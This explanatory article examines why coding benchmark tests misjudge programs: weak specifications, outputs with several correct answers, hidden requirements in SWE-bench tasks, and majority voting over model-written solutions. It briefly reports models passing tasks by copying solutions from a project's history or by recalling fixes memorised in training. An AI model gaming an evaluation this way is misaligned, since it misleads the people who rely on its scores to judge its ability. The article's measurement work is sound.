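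The builders found 60 of the weak specifications by checking whether the postconditions rejected outputs known to be wrong. They made these outputs by adding errors to the reference solutions or by changing correct outputs. People found the other 72 by reading the specifications. Fourteen of those came from a review of the preconditions, where a mistake can make a generator produce illegal inputs despite its proof. Every reference solution also had to pass the contest site's own tests.

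Verified solutions are not available for every problem. The builders considered 3,654 problems and excluded 2,294 at the start, mostly because Verus could not handle features such as decimal numbers or complex data structures. Another 354 failed because neither a coding agent nor a human expert could complete the proof within the limit of 20 minutes per stage. The remaining problems are easier than average. Only 8% of those from LeetCode are rated hard, compared with 24% of the problems the builders started with.

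Language models may reduce the work involved. GPT-5.5, a model from April 2026, wrote a valid proof on its first attempt for 13.8% of the problems when given a specification and a correct program. On a sample of 200 problems, it succeeded on 48.5% when it could revise its proof up to ten times using Verus's error messages.

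## When more than one output is correct

A correct output from a reference solution can still make a bad test. If a problem has several right answers, an exact comparison with the stored output rejects programs that give a different one. Contest benchmarks can avoid this by using checkers, which decide whether an output meets the problem's conditions. Many tests in repository benchmarks have a related fault that is harder to repair. They require a name, value or message that the task description never mentions.

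### One graph, six right answers

If a graph has arrows from 1 to 2, 2 to 3 and 3 to 4, its only valid topological order is 1 2 3 4. Without the arrow from 2 to 3, six orders are valid, because 1 only has to come before 2, and 3 before 4. A graph with *n* nodes and no arrows has *n*! valid orders, or 3,628,800 for ten nodes.

A node becomes available once a program has printed every node that points to it. Correct programs print the nodes in different orders because they store the available nodes differently.

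| Which available node the program prints next | Output |
|---|---|
| The one with the smallest number | 1 2 3 4 |
| The one that has been available longest | 1 3 2 4 |
| The one that became available last | 3 4 1 2 |

Whichever output the builder stores, an exact comparison fails the other two programs. Running several reference solutions doesn't help, because they disagree even though all of them are right. A builder who keeps only unanimous outputs would throw away a valid input.

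Multiple correct outputs are easier to handle when they differ only in the order of a set's elements, because the grading software can sort the program's list and the expected list before comparing them. HumanEval's problem 58 makes this step unnecessary by requiring sorted output.

Checks on decimal outputs need a tolerance, because computers round at each step. In Python, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. A fixed tolerance of a millionth would accept both, but it is too loose for very small answers and too strict for very large ones. If the right answer is 0.0000005, it also accepts 0. At ten billion, neighboring numbers in the usual 64-bit format are almost two millionths apart, so only an exact match passes. A tolerance proportional to the answer avoids both problems.

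### What a checker does

For the topological sort, a checker can test the problem's conditions directly:

```python
def check(n, arrows, output):
    if sorted(output) != list(range(1, n + 1)):
        return "wrong: each node must appear exactly once"
    place = {node: i for i, node in enumerate(output)}
    for a, b in arrows:
        if place[a] > place[b]:
            return f"wrong: {a} must come before {b}"
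    return "correct"
```

With arrows from 1 to 2 and from 3 to 4, it gives these verdicts:

| Output | Verdict |
|---|---|
| 3 4 1 2 | Correct |
| 1 2 4 3 | Wrong: 3 must come before 4 |
| 1 2 3 4 4 | Wrong: each node must appear exactly once |

This checker never uses the reference solution's output, but some checkers need it. If the task is to print a shortest route between two towns, a checker can confirm that the roads exist and add up their lengths, but it needs the reference output for the minimum length. If a program finds a legal route shorter than the reference's, the reference solution is wrong.

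### Checkers written by models

Many contest problems need a checker. In HardTests, He and colleagues found that 25.4% of the problems required more than a direct comparison of text. If a benchmark with a similar share of such problems compared outputs exactly, it could reject correct programs on up to about a quarter of its tasks. Wang and colleagues compared CodeContests+ with seven earlier datasets, including LiveCodeBench and TACO, and found that none had checkers made for particular problems. The lack of these checkers was one reason correct programs failed in CodeContests.

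GPT-4o wrote the checkers for HardTests. Each checker takes the test input and two outputs, and returns whether the outputs are equivalent. It first compares the reference solutions' outputs with each other, and later compares the output of a model's program with the stored output. A checker that is too strict makes correct reference solutions appear to disagree, so the builder may discard the problem, while one that is too lenient lets wrong programs pass.

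The prompt for GPT-4o recommends comparing outputs as sets when their order does not matter. A model could easily misapply this advice to the topological sort, where several orders are correct but others are wrong. A set comparison would accept all 24 orders of four nodes, although only six are valid.

A builder can test a checker on outputs already known to be right or wrong. Outputs from different accepted programs reveal a checker that is too strict. To find one that is too lenient, the builder needs wrong outputs, which can be made by slightly changing correct ones. For example, the checker above would accept 1 2 3 4 4 without its first condition. VeriContest used altered outputs in a similar way to find weak formal specifications.

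Model-written checkers need such tests, since Shi and colleagues had to repair some of the checkers in CodeContests+. Before the repairs, the CodeContests+ test suites rejected a slightly smaller share of wrong programs on problems with several correct outputs than on problems with only one. Checkers that accept wrong outputs may explain part of that gap, but the two groups of problems also differ in other ways.

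### Requirements that the task never states

Repository tasks rarely have a checker that accepts every valid fix. Developers wrote most of the tests described below to confirm their own fixes, so models did not cause their faults. A model that generates tests from the developers' fix can introduce the same fault, as happened with some of the new tests in *SWE-ABS*.

The following examples are from SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes the pylint and sympy tasks, and *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (Aggarwal and Hu, 2026) describes the two from Django, a web framework.

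| Task | What the description covers | What the tests also require |
|---|---|---|
| pylint-4551 | A diagram tool should read Python type hints | A function named `get_annotation` |
| django-16667 | A date field should not crash on a huge year, month or day | The exact return value "0-0-0" |
| django-13794 | A template filter should join a string to a "lazy" one, which Django computes only when needed | Adding two lazy whole numbers |
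| sympy-18199 | A function that finds roots misses the root 0 | Fixes for two other reported bugs |

In the pylint task, the test file imports `get_annotation` by name. If a model solves the problem but gives its function a different name, the import fails and none of the tests in that file can run. In django-16667, a model could stop the crash by returning the values the user submitted, as the date field already does for other invalid dates, but this solution would fail the test.

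Benchmark builders have good reason to hide tests, but *Relic* (2026) distinguishes hidden test instances from hidden requirements. If a task mentions only JSON and CSV files, a test may use a JSON file that was not shown to the model, but a test that needs a third format adds a requirement that can't be inferred from the task.

Occasionally the project's expected output is wrong. The blog post *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* gives an example from flipt, a tool for switching software features on and off. One of its operators should return true when a value is not in a list. The test supplies the value 3 and the list [5, 3.14159, 4] but expects false. The developers had built the operator incorrectly and later fixed it, but the benchmark took its tests from the version before the fix.

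### OpenAI's two audits

OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified in 2024 to filter out unfair SWE-bench tasks. Three experts reviewed each of 1,699 tasks, and OpenAI kept 500. In February 2026, it published an audit of 138 of those 500 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six software engineers independently reviewed each of the 138, and another team rechecked any fault they reported.

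The reviewers found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138 tasks. The counts in the last column are calculated from OpenAI's percentages.

| Main fault | Share of audited tasks | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Tests require one particular implementation | 35.5% | 49 |
| Tests check behavior the description leaves out | 18.8% | 26 |
| Other faults | 5.1% | 7 |

These rates apply only to the tasks OpenAI audited, which exclude the 362 of 500 that o3 solved reliably. The 82 faulty tasks make up 16.4% of the full benchmark. Auditing tasks that a model fails is also more likely to find tests that are too strict. Audits that start from accepted patches, such as *UTBoost*, are better at finding tests that are too weak.

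OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, then audited that too. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of its 731 public tasks were broken. An automated filter first examined the tasks, the tests and models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks. Two separate reviews of the flagged tasks followed:

- AI agents investigated each task several times, with access to its code, and a researcher made the final decision. This review judged 200 tasks broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark.
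- Five experienced engineers reviewed each task and formed a view before seeing the filter's analysis. This review judged 249 broken, or 34.1%.

OpenAI sorted the faults into four kinds: tests that are too strict, descriptions that omit requirements, tests that check too little, and descriptions that mislead. In one task, the description shows a line of text with one space at the start, but the hidden test requires two, so a model that follows the description exactly will fail.

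The engineers chose weak tests as the main fault for 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, and the reviewing agents did so for 4.1%. According to Aggarwal and Hu, another team built a corrected version, SWE-Bench Pro Verified, and repaired 75 of the 731 tasks (10.3%) because their tests were too narrow. That share is a rough minimum for overly strict tests, because the team started from publicly reported problems and may have missed others.

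*SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* audited 100 random tasks with Claude's help and reached a different conclusion about which fault is more common, finding mostly lenient tests. For example, one task was to let users register with an invitation but no email address, yet both tests supplied an email address. The selection method may explain some of the disagreement, because OpenAI's filter used records of failed attempts and a random sample does not.

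Strict tests do not necessarily make benchmark scores too low overall. METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) compared the automated grader with decisions by maintainers, the people who decide which changes a project accepts. The maintainers' acceptance rate was about 24 percentage points lower than the grader's pass rate, even after adjusting for the maintainers' 68% acceptance rate for the original human fixes. Maintainers can reject working code for reasons such as style, so weak tests may not account for the whole gap.

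OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of SWE-bench Pro without naming a replacement. Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, had already replaced the benchmark with DeepSWE because some models were copying solutions from a project's history, as The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reported. But *TestJack* found that DeepSWE's tests accept many wrong patches.

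### How much strict tests cost

In November 2026, Aggarwal and Hu measured the effect of strict tests across all of SWE-bench Verified. They asked two language models whether every reasonable correct fix would pass each task's tests. The models saw only the description and the tests, and a task counted as overspecified if both answered no. On tasks with known answers, this method flagged 100 of 112 overspecified tasks and 4 of 94 fair ones.

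It flagged 23% of Verified and 35% of SWE-bench Pro. The top 30 public submissions to Verified solved an average of 31% of the flagged tasks and 88% of the others. That gap could arise because the flagged tasks are harder, so Aggarwal and Hu also changed the tests:

1. They collected 2,186 patches for flagged tasks that had failed the tests for the fix but broken nothing else.
2. Claude Opus 5.5 loosened the requirements that the description left open, without seeing any of these patches.
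3. The researchers kept a loosened test only if the unfixed code still failed it, and the developers' fix and previously accepted patches still passed.
4. They ran the 2,186 patches again, and 61% passed.

Loosening any test makes it accept more patches, including wrong ones. As a control, the researchers made the model loosen tests for 79 tasks that neither judge had flagged, and 29% of the patches that had failed then passed. When the model was allowed to decline, it left all 79 unchanged. This suggests that strict tests had rejected many correct patches, but some of the 61% are probably wrong.

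If all the newly passing patches were correct, each of the 30 submissions would gain between 33 and 60 solved tasks, and 28 would change rank. Aggarwal and Hu treat these gains as upper bounds.

The best systems now pass most of these tests anyway. A system with the 97% score reported in September 2026 fails only 15 of the 500 tasks, so it must solve at least 102 of the 117 flagged ones. It might guess the missing details, infer them from the project's code, or remember them from training. OpenAI found evidence of memorization in GPT-5.2, which solved 31 tasks the company considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required an `edit_only` parameter that the description did not specify, and the model's reasoning mentioned the Django version that introduced it. A model can therefore pass a strict test because it saw the original fix in training.

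Longer descriptions do not always remove the problem. *SWE-Milestone* (2026) is a benchmark of 98 development milestones from seven projects, with descriptions that average 1,348 words. In October 2026, Ding found that 25 of the 98 depend on a name or file path that the description does not state. Milestones with such a dependency failed in 80.6% of runs, compared with 48.4% for the rest. The ranking of models barely changed, as one would expect if the missing details lowered every model's score by about the same amount. The two groups may also differ in difficulty, so the missing details may not explain the whole gap in failure rates.

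### Better descriptions, looser tests or fewer tasks

The most direct remedy is to add the missing requirement to the description. SWE-bench Pro does this with lists of requirements and interfaces, yet Aggarwal and Hu still flagged more than a third of its tasks. The lists can also be too detailed. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* found that they often include details of the original fix that no test checks, which leaves the model fewer decisions to make.

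*Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) screens its descriptions more strictly. Three models from different families receive the hidden tests but not the original fix, and all three must rate the description as specific enough. This can catch a missing name, but a person or model writing a description to fit the tests may copy an arbitrary choice from them.

Sometimes a complete description gives away part of the fix. *SWE-Proof* (2026) requires descriptions to cover everything the tests check without revealing anything new about the fix, and reports that a minority of tasks cannot meet both conditions. In django-16667, for instance, telling the model to return "0-0-0" would reveal part of the solution.

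For arbitrary details like this, loosening the test is better. A test for django-16667 could check that the date field does not crash and that the form treats the date as invalid, without requiring a particular intermediate value. But loosening a test can remove a requirement that matters. One of Aggarwal and Hu's loosened tests accepted any absolute file path containing the word "pylint", including wrong ones such as `/tmp/pylint`. Their checks on loosened tests could not detect this because the checks included no patches known to be wrong.

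Yao and colleagues decide what a test may require by distinguishing stated behavior, implied behavior, and incidental behavior, which only the reference solution has. A test should not require incidental behavior. Implied behavior is harder to judge, and they call a requirement ambiguous if the description doesn't state it and more than half of the models skip it. But models may skip behavior they could have inferred, because training that rewards passing tests gives no reward for behavior the tests don't check.

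Builders can also drop doubtful tasks. *SWE-sweep* (2026) screens out bugs whose hidden tests would reject a reasonable fix. In a sample of 50 bugs from the final dataset, at least three of four human reviewers judged each bug's tests fair. Removing flagged tasks from an existing benchmark has a bigger drawback, because they are often the ones that separate strong systems. Dropping all 117 flagged tasks from Verified would raise the top submissions' average score from about 75% to 88%.

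Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro*, the web page for Scale AI's benchmark of that name, lists the removal of ambiguous tasks as one way other benchmarks oversimplify developers' work. Developers do have to interpret vague requests, but they can usually ask for clarification. A benchmark can keep a vague description and still be fair if its tests accept every reasonable interpretation. If the tests accept only one, the builder should state which one or drop the task.

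## When there is no trusted solution to run

A newly written problem has no accepted solutions, and if a language model wrote it, perhaps nobody has ever solved it. Benchmark builders then have to rely on model-written programs. They usually run several and store the output that most of them produce. Voting removes isolated mistakes but not shared ones, and programs from similar models can be based on the same misinterpretation of the problem. Taking expected outputs from the program under test is riskier still, because the tests then record its mistakes as correct behavior.

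### Letting programs vote

Builders can take a majority vote among model-written programs just as they do among human solutions.

*rStar-Coder* (2025), a dataset for training models on competition problems, got its expected outputs by running programs written by the reasoning model QwQ-32B and taking a vote on their results. Running programs avoids the calculation mistakes that models make when they work out an answer in text.

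Suppose the task is to return the second-largest distinct value in a list of positive whole numbers, or −1 if there is none. A model writes five programs. A and B are correct, and the other three are:

```python
import heapq

def program_c(values):
    return sorted(values)[-2:][0]

def program_d(values):
    return heapq.nlargest(2, values)[-1]

def program_e(values):
    largest = second = 0
    for v in values:
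        if v >= largest:
            second = largest
            largest = v
    return second
```

All three overlook the word "distinct". Program E also misses any number that comes after the largest one.

| Input | Right output | A | B | C | D | E | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| [4, 9, 7] | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 4 | 7 (right) |
| [5, 5, 3] | 3 | 3 | 3 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 (wrong) |
| [6] | −1 | −1 | −1 | 6 | 6 | 0 | None |

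On the first input, the vote corrects a mistake that only E makes. On the second, it turns a shared misreading into the expected output, so correct programs will fail the test. Requiring four of the five programs to agree would remove the wrong test, but it would also remove the only two inputs that can expose a program that ignores "distinct" or the −1 rule, leaving an easy suite.

If each program is right with probability *p* and mistakes are independent, the chance that at least three of five are right is

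$$\sum_{k=3}^{5}\binom{5}{k}p^{k}(1-p)^{5-k}$$

If five programs are each right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, the chance that at least three are right is 94%. If each is right only 40% of the time, the chance is 32%, so voting can do worse than picking one program at random. The loss is smaller if the wrong programs give different outputs, because the right output can then win with fewer than three votes.

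*DuET* (2026) also has the model write pseudocode, an informal outline of a program, and trace it on the input without running anything. A weighted vote then combines the traced answers with the outputs of ordinary programs. A coding or tracing mistake affects only one of these two sources, but a misreading of the problem can affect both, because the model works from the same problem statement each time.

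### Scoring programs and tests together

A model can also write complete tests, and agreement between tests and programs is further evidence about both. *CodeT* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) uses this agreement to choose the best of many programs written by the same model. It groups programs that pass exactly the same tests, then scores each group by multiplying the number of programs in it by the number of tests they pass.

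Their example is the task of squaring a number, with three programs and five tests. The table supplies specific programs and tests that fit this example.

| Test | `x * x` | `x ** 2` | `x + x` |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 gives 9 | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| 0 gives 0 | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| 2 gives 4 | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| 3 gives 6 | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| 1 gives 2 | Fail | Fail | Pass |

The doubling program passes the most tests, but it is alone in its group and scores 1 × 4 = 4. The two squaring programs score 2 × 3 = 6 and win. If the model had written one more doubling program, that group would have scored 8 and won. Chen, Zhang and colleagues say the method assumes that wrong programs are usually diverse, so two of them rarely pass the same tests by chance.

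They compared the method with a plain vote, which runs the programs on the test inputs, groups them by their outputs and picks one from the largest group. The table shows how often the chosen program was correct when choosing from 100 programs per problem.

| Model and benchmark | Random program | Plain vote | CodeT |
|---|---|---|---|
| code-davinci-002, HumanEval | 47.0% | 55.1% | 65.8% |
| code-davinci-002, MBPP | 58.1% | 62.0% | 67.7% |
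| CodeGen 16B, HumanEval | 29.7% | 27.3% | 36.7% |
| CodeGen 16B, MBPP | 42.4% | 41.0% | 49.5% |

With the weaker CodeGen model, the plain vote did slightly worse than a random choice, which can happen when most programs are wrong. CodeT did better than both every time. But even in its best HumanEval result, CodeT ranked a wrong program first for about a third of the problems, too many for its top choices to serve as reference solutions. These models are from 2022, and current ones solve nearly all of HumanEval.

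*Consistency Meets Verification* (2026) uses the same kind of agreement to filter tests rather than to choose a program. Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *MineValiCoder*, check both, in three stages:

1. The model writes several sets of tests. For each test, the system hides the expected output and asks the model to predict it again. It keeps the test only if the two answers match.
2. The model uses each set to improve a separate program.
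3. The programs and tests then score each other. A program gains from passing tests with high scores, and a test gains when programs with high scores pass it.

The first stage exists because a wrong test can lead the model to break its program. In one of the paper's examples, a test gives 6 as the square of 4, and the model changes its program to return *x* + 2. Asking twice catches a slip that the model makes only once, but not a misreading of the problem, since a model that overlooks "distinct" will probably answer 5 for [5, 5, 3] both times.

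The programs that MineValiCoder chose solved 96.3% of HumanEval's problems but only 51.3% of LiveCodeBench's. A benchmark builder who needs expected outputs for new contest problems is working with problems more like LiveCodeBench's.

### Checking stated outputs against one program

In Nexus, several model agents discuss the expected outputs. A model then writes one implementation from the problem description, and the system runs it on every input. If the program's output differs from the expected output, a model uses the description, the program and the error message to revise the expected output. This loop runs up to five times.

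The table shows the results for GPT-4.1-mini, a small model from 2025. The first two columns give the gain in accuracy, in percentage points, over asking the model once. The last two give the share of problems on which all 20 outputs were right.

| Benchmark | Gain from the program alone | Gain from discussion and program | All right, asked once | All right, full Nexus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 5.0 | 13.5 | 27.4% | 65.9% |
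| MBPP | 4.0 | 8.6 | 37.4% | 56.4% |
| TestEval | 18.2 | 25.8 | 3.4% | 32.2% |
| LiveCodeBench | 8.5 | 11.1 | 4.7% | 16.8% |
| ULT | 1.7 | 3.7 | 0.9% | 6.0% |

On short functions, the program helped less than discussion did. On TestEval it helped far more, and most of the gain came from the first round of corrections. The full system still produced at least one wrong output for a third of the problems in HumanEval and five-sixths of those in LiveCodeBench.

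Huang, Du and colleagues acknowledge that the implementation may be imperfect, but the loop revises only the expected output. If the agents correctly propose 3 for [5, 5, 3] and the implementation is program C, the loop could lead the model to change the 3 to a 5. The researchers also did not compare Nexus with simply storing the implementation's own outputs, so it is hard to tell how much the loop adds.

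### Fifteen votes that went wrong

The 15 disputed Codeforces outputs that Xie and colleagues examined provide a direct check on voting. Human solutions agreed on an answer for 1,795 inputs. For 15 of those inputs, voting among model-written programs that had passed the sample tests produced a different answer, which was wrong each time.

Voting gave the wrong output for 15 inputs, 13 from one problem and two from another. That is under 1% of the inputs, but the error rate is higher when counted by problem. If the vote had supplied the expected outputs, the tests for 2 of the 41 problems, or about 5%, would have rejected every correct program.

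About 11% of the model-written attempts that passed the sample tests were wrong. If 15 programs voted and each had an independent 11% chance of being wrong, most of them would be wrong about once in 20,000 votes. In the experiment, most were wrong about once in 120 votes. The difference arises partly because some problems are harder than others and partly because several programs made the same mistake.

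Brute force confirmed the human answer only for the first problem. For the second, the evidence is that three human solutions that had passed Codeforces' full tests gave the same answer. The check cannot reveal cases where models and people made the same mistake. It also relied on reliable sample tests, which had already removed many bad programs and which a new problem may lack. Xie and colleagues' own method starts from an accepted solution, and they had not yet extended it to problems without one.

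### Tests that copy the program's mistakes

In all these methods, the expected outputs come from programs separate from the one the benchmark will grade. A test writer who reads the program under test loses that separation. For example, a model given program C may decide that [5, 5, 3] should return 5 because the program does.

*On the risk of coding before testing* (Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis, 2026) measured how often this hides a mistake. Five models, including GPT-5-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, wrote ten programs for each task in HumanEval+, MBPP and BigCodeBench, a benchmark of tasks that use software libraries. For each task, the researchers kept the wrong program that failed the fewest reference tests, unless it failed more than half of them. The models then wrote tests under different conditions. A test counted as detecting the fault only if the wrong program failed it and the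 reference solution passed it.

Tests that a model wrote from the task description alone detected about 25% of the faults. When it wrote the tests after the faulty program in the same conversation, they detected about 14%. In a separate comparison, adding the faulty code to the description lowered detection by 9.1 to 18.2 percentage points, depending on the model. Removing the description and leaving only the code lowered detection by only another 1.9 points on average.

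Prompting the model to reason step by step or check its own tests did not reverse the loss. With self-checking, Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote 7,789 tests instead of 4,374 but detected fewer faults. Tests written from the description detected the most faults, even though their inputs were often the least likely to make the wrong program and the reference solution behave differently. This suggests that their expected outputs were more often right.

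Code in the prompt is not always harmful. In *Measuring the Influence of Incorrect Code on Test Generation*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) gave 11 models the task description with either correct or incorrect code. On HumanEval problems, 80.4% of the tests were right with correct code and 57.1% with incorrect code. They also found that models were less easily misled by their own code, which makes the result from the shared conversation more worrying, since the model had written the faulty program itself.

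Models judge existing tests in a similar way. Konstantinou, Degiovanni and Papadakis (2024), in *Can we find bugs using LLM-generated oracles?*, gave four models correct checks for methods from 24 Java projects. With the whole class and its documentation in the prompt, GPT-4o-mini accepted 60.3% of these checks when the code was correct and 46.6% when it contained a small injected error. On other Java tests, replacing the test and variable names with meaningless ones lowered the model's accuracy from 62.5% to 47.1%. Names such as "shouldThrowForExistingPath" describe what the developer intended, and without them a model must rely mostly on the code.

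### Faults that tests keep in place

A *regression test* records a program's current behavior so that developers notice later changes. *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* (Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis, 2026) studies what happens when the recorded behavior is wrong.

The researchers took 145 past code changes from three Python projects, SciPy, Qiskit and pandas, and added one small error at a time to the changed code. They kept only errors that the project's own tests missed but a model-written test could catch. Claude Haiku 4.5 then wrote a test for each faulty version without seeing the correct one. It had up to six turns to produce a test that passed and ran the changed lines. The researchers then ran each test on both the faulty and correct versions.

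| On the faulty code | On the correct code | Effect of the test | SciPy | Qiskit | pandas |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passes | Fails | Enforces the error | 16.9% | 8.4% | 16.9% |
| Fails | Passes | Reveals the error | 2.6% | 2.4% | 4.8% |
| Passes | Passes | Misses the error | 64.6% | 69.5% | 41.4% |
| Fails | Fails | Is invalid | 15.9% | 19.7% | 37.0% |

In one SciPy example, a bug reversed a check for a missing optimizer, so an ordinary call to the function crashed. The model wrote a test that required the crash, so a repaired function would have failed it.

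The procedure explains part of the gap between enforcing and revealing tests. Existing tools accept a test only if it passes on the code they are given, so they revise or discard any test that reveals an error. The revealing tests in the table are the ones that still failed when the model ran out of turns, and an ordinary tool would have discarded them.

Between 83% and 91% of the enforcing tests still protected their error at the end of the history that the researchers followed, and nearly all the others stopped doing so because developers had rewritten the faulty code. The projects' own tests later caught the error in 36% of the SciPy cases but only 6% to 8% of the Qiskit and pandas cases.

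The errors were artificial, some were unrealistic, and a stronger model might notice more of them. But a benchmark builder who has a model write tests from a project's current code runs the same risk, because a test that enforces an existing bug would fail every model that fixes it.

### Slow programs and small inputs

A reference program written by a model doesn't have to be fast, so a benchmark builder can ask for a brute-force program, which is easier to get right. Huang, Zhang and colleagues describe a system called ALGO whose model-written reference program uses exhaustive search.

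The Codeforces problem Backspace, in which pressing backspace in place of some letters of one string may produce another, is a good example. A brute-force program tries every choice of keys:

```python
from itertools import product

def possible(first, second):
    for keys in product([True, False], repeat=len(first)):
        typed = []
        for letter, press in zip(first, keys):
            if press:
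                typed.append(letter)
            elif typed:
                typed.pop()
        if "".join(typed) == second:
            return True
    return False
```

A string of 100,000 letters has 2^100,000 choices, so this program is useless for full-size inputs. But only 126 strings of one to six letters can be made from "a" and "b", which gives 15,876 pairs. Checking every pair takes at most about a million tries, which a computer can finish in seconds.

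A builder can therefore have a model write a fast solution and compare the two programs on all 15,876 pairs. The fast method compares the strings from the right and, at a mismatch, skips two letters of the first string, the one replaced by backspace and the one that backspace deletes. A program that skips only one letter wrongly answers "yes" for "ab" and "a", one of the smallest pairs in the set. If the two programs agree on every pair, the builder has much better reason to use the fast one on long strings, although it may still have faults that appear only at full size.

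A brute-force program whose author overlooks "distinct" will still return 5 for [5, 5, 3]. A person can work out the correct output in seconds, ideally before seeing any program's answer. This check is most needed on inputs where the programs' votes split. A split may also mean that the problem statement is unclear. The builder of a new problem, unlike someone who copies one from a contest, can rewrite the statement before anyone is graded on it.
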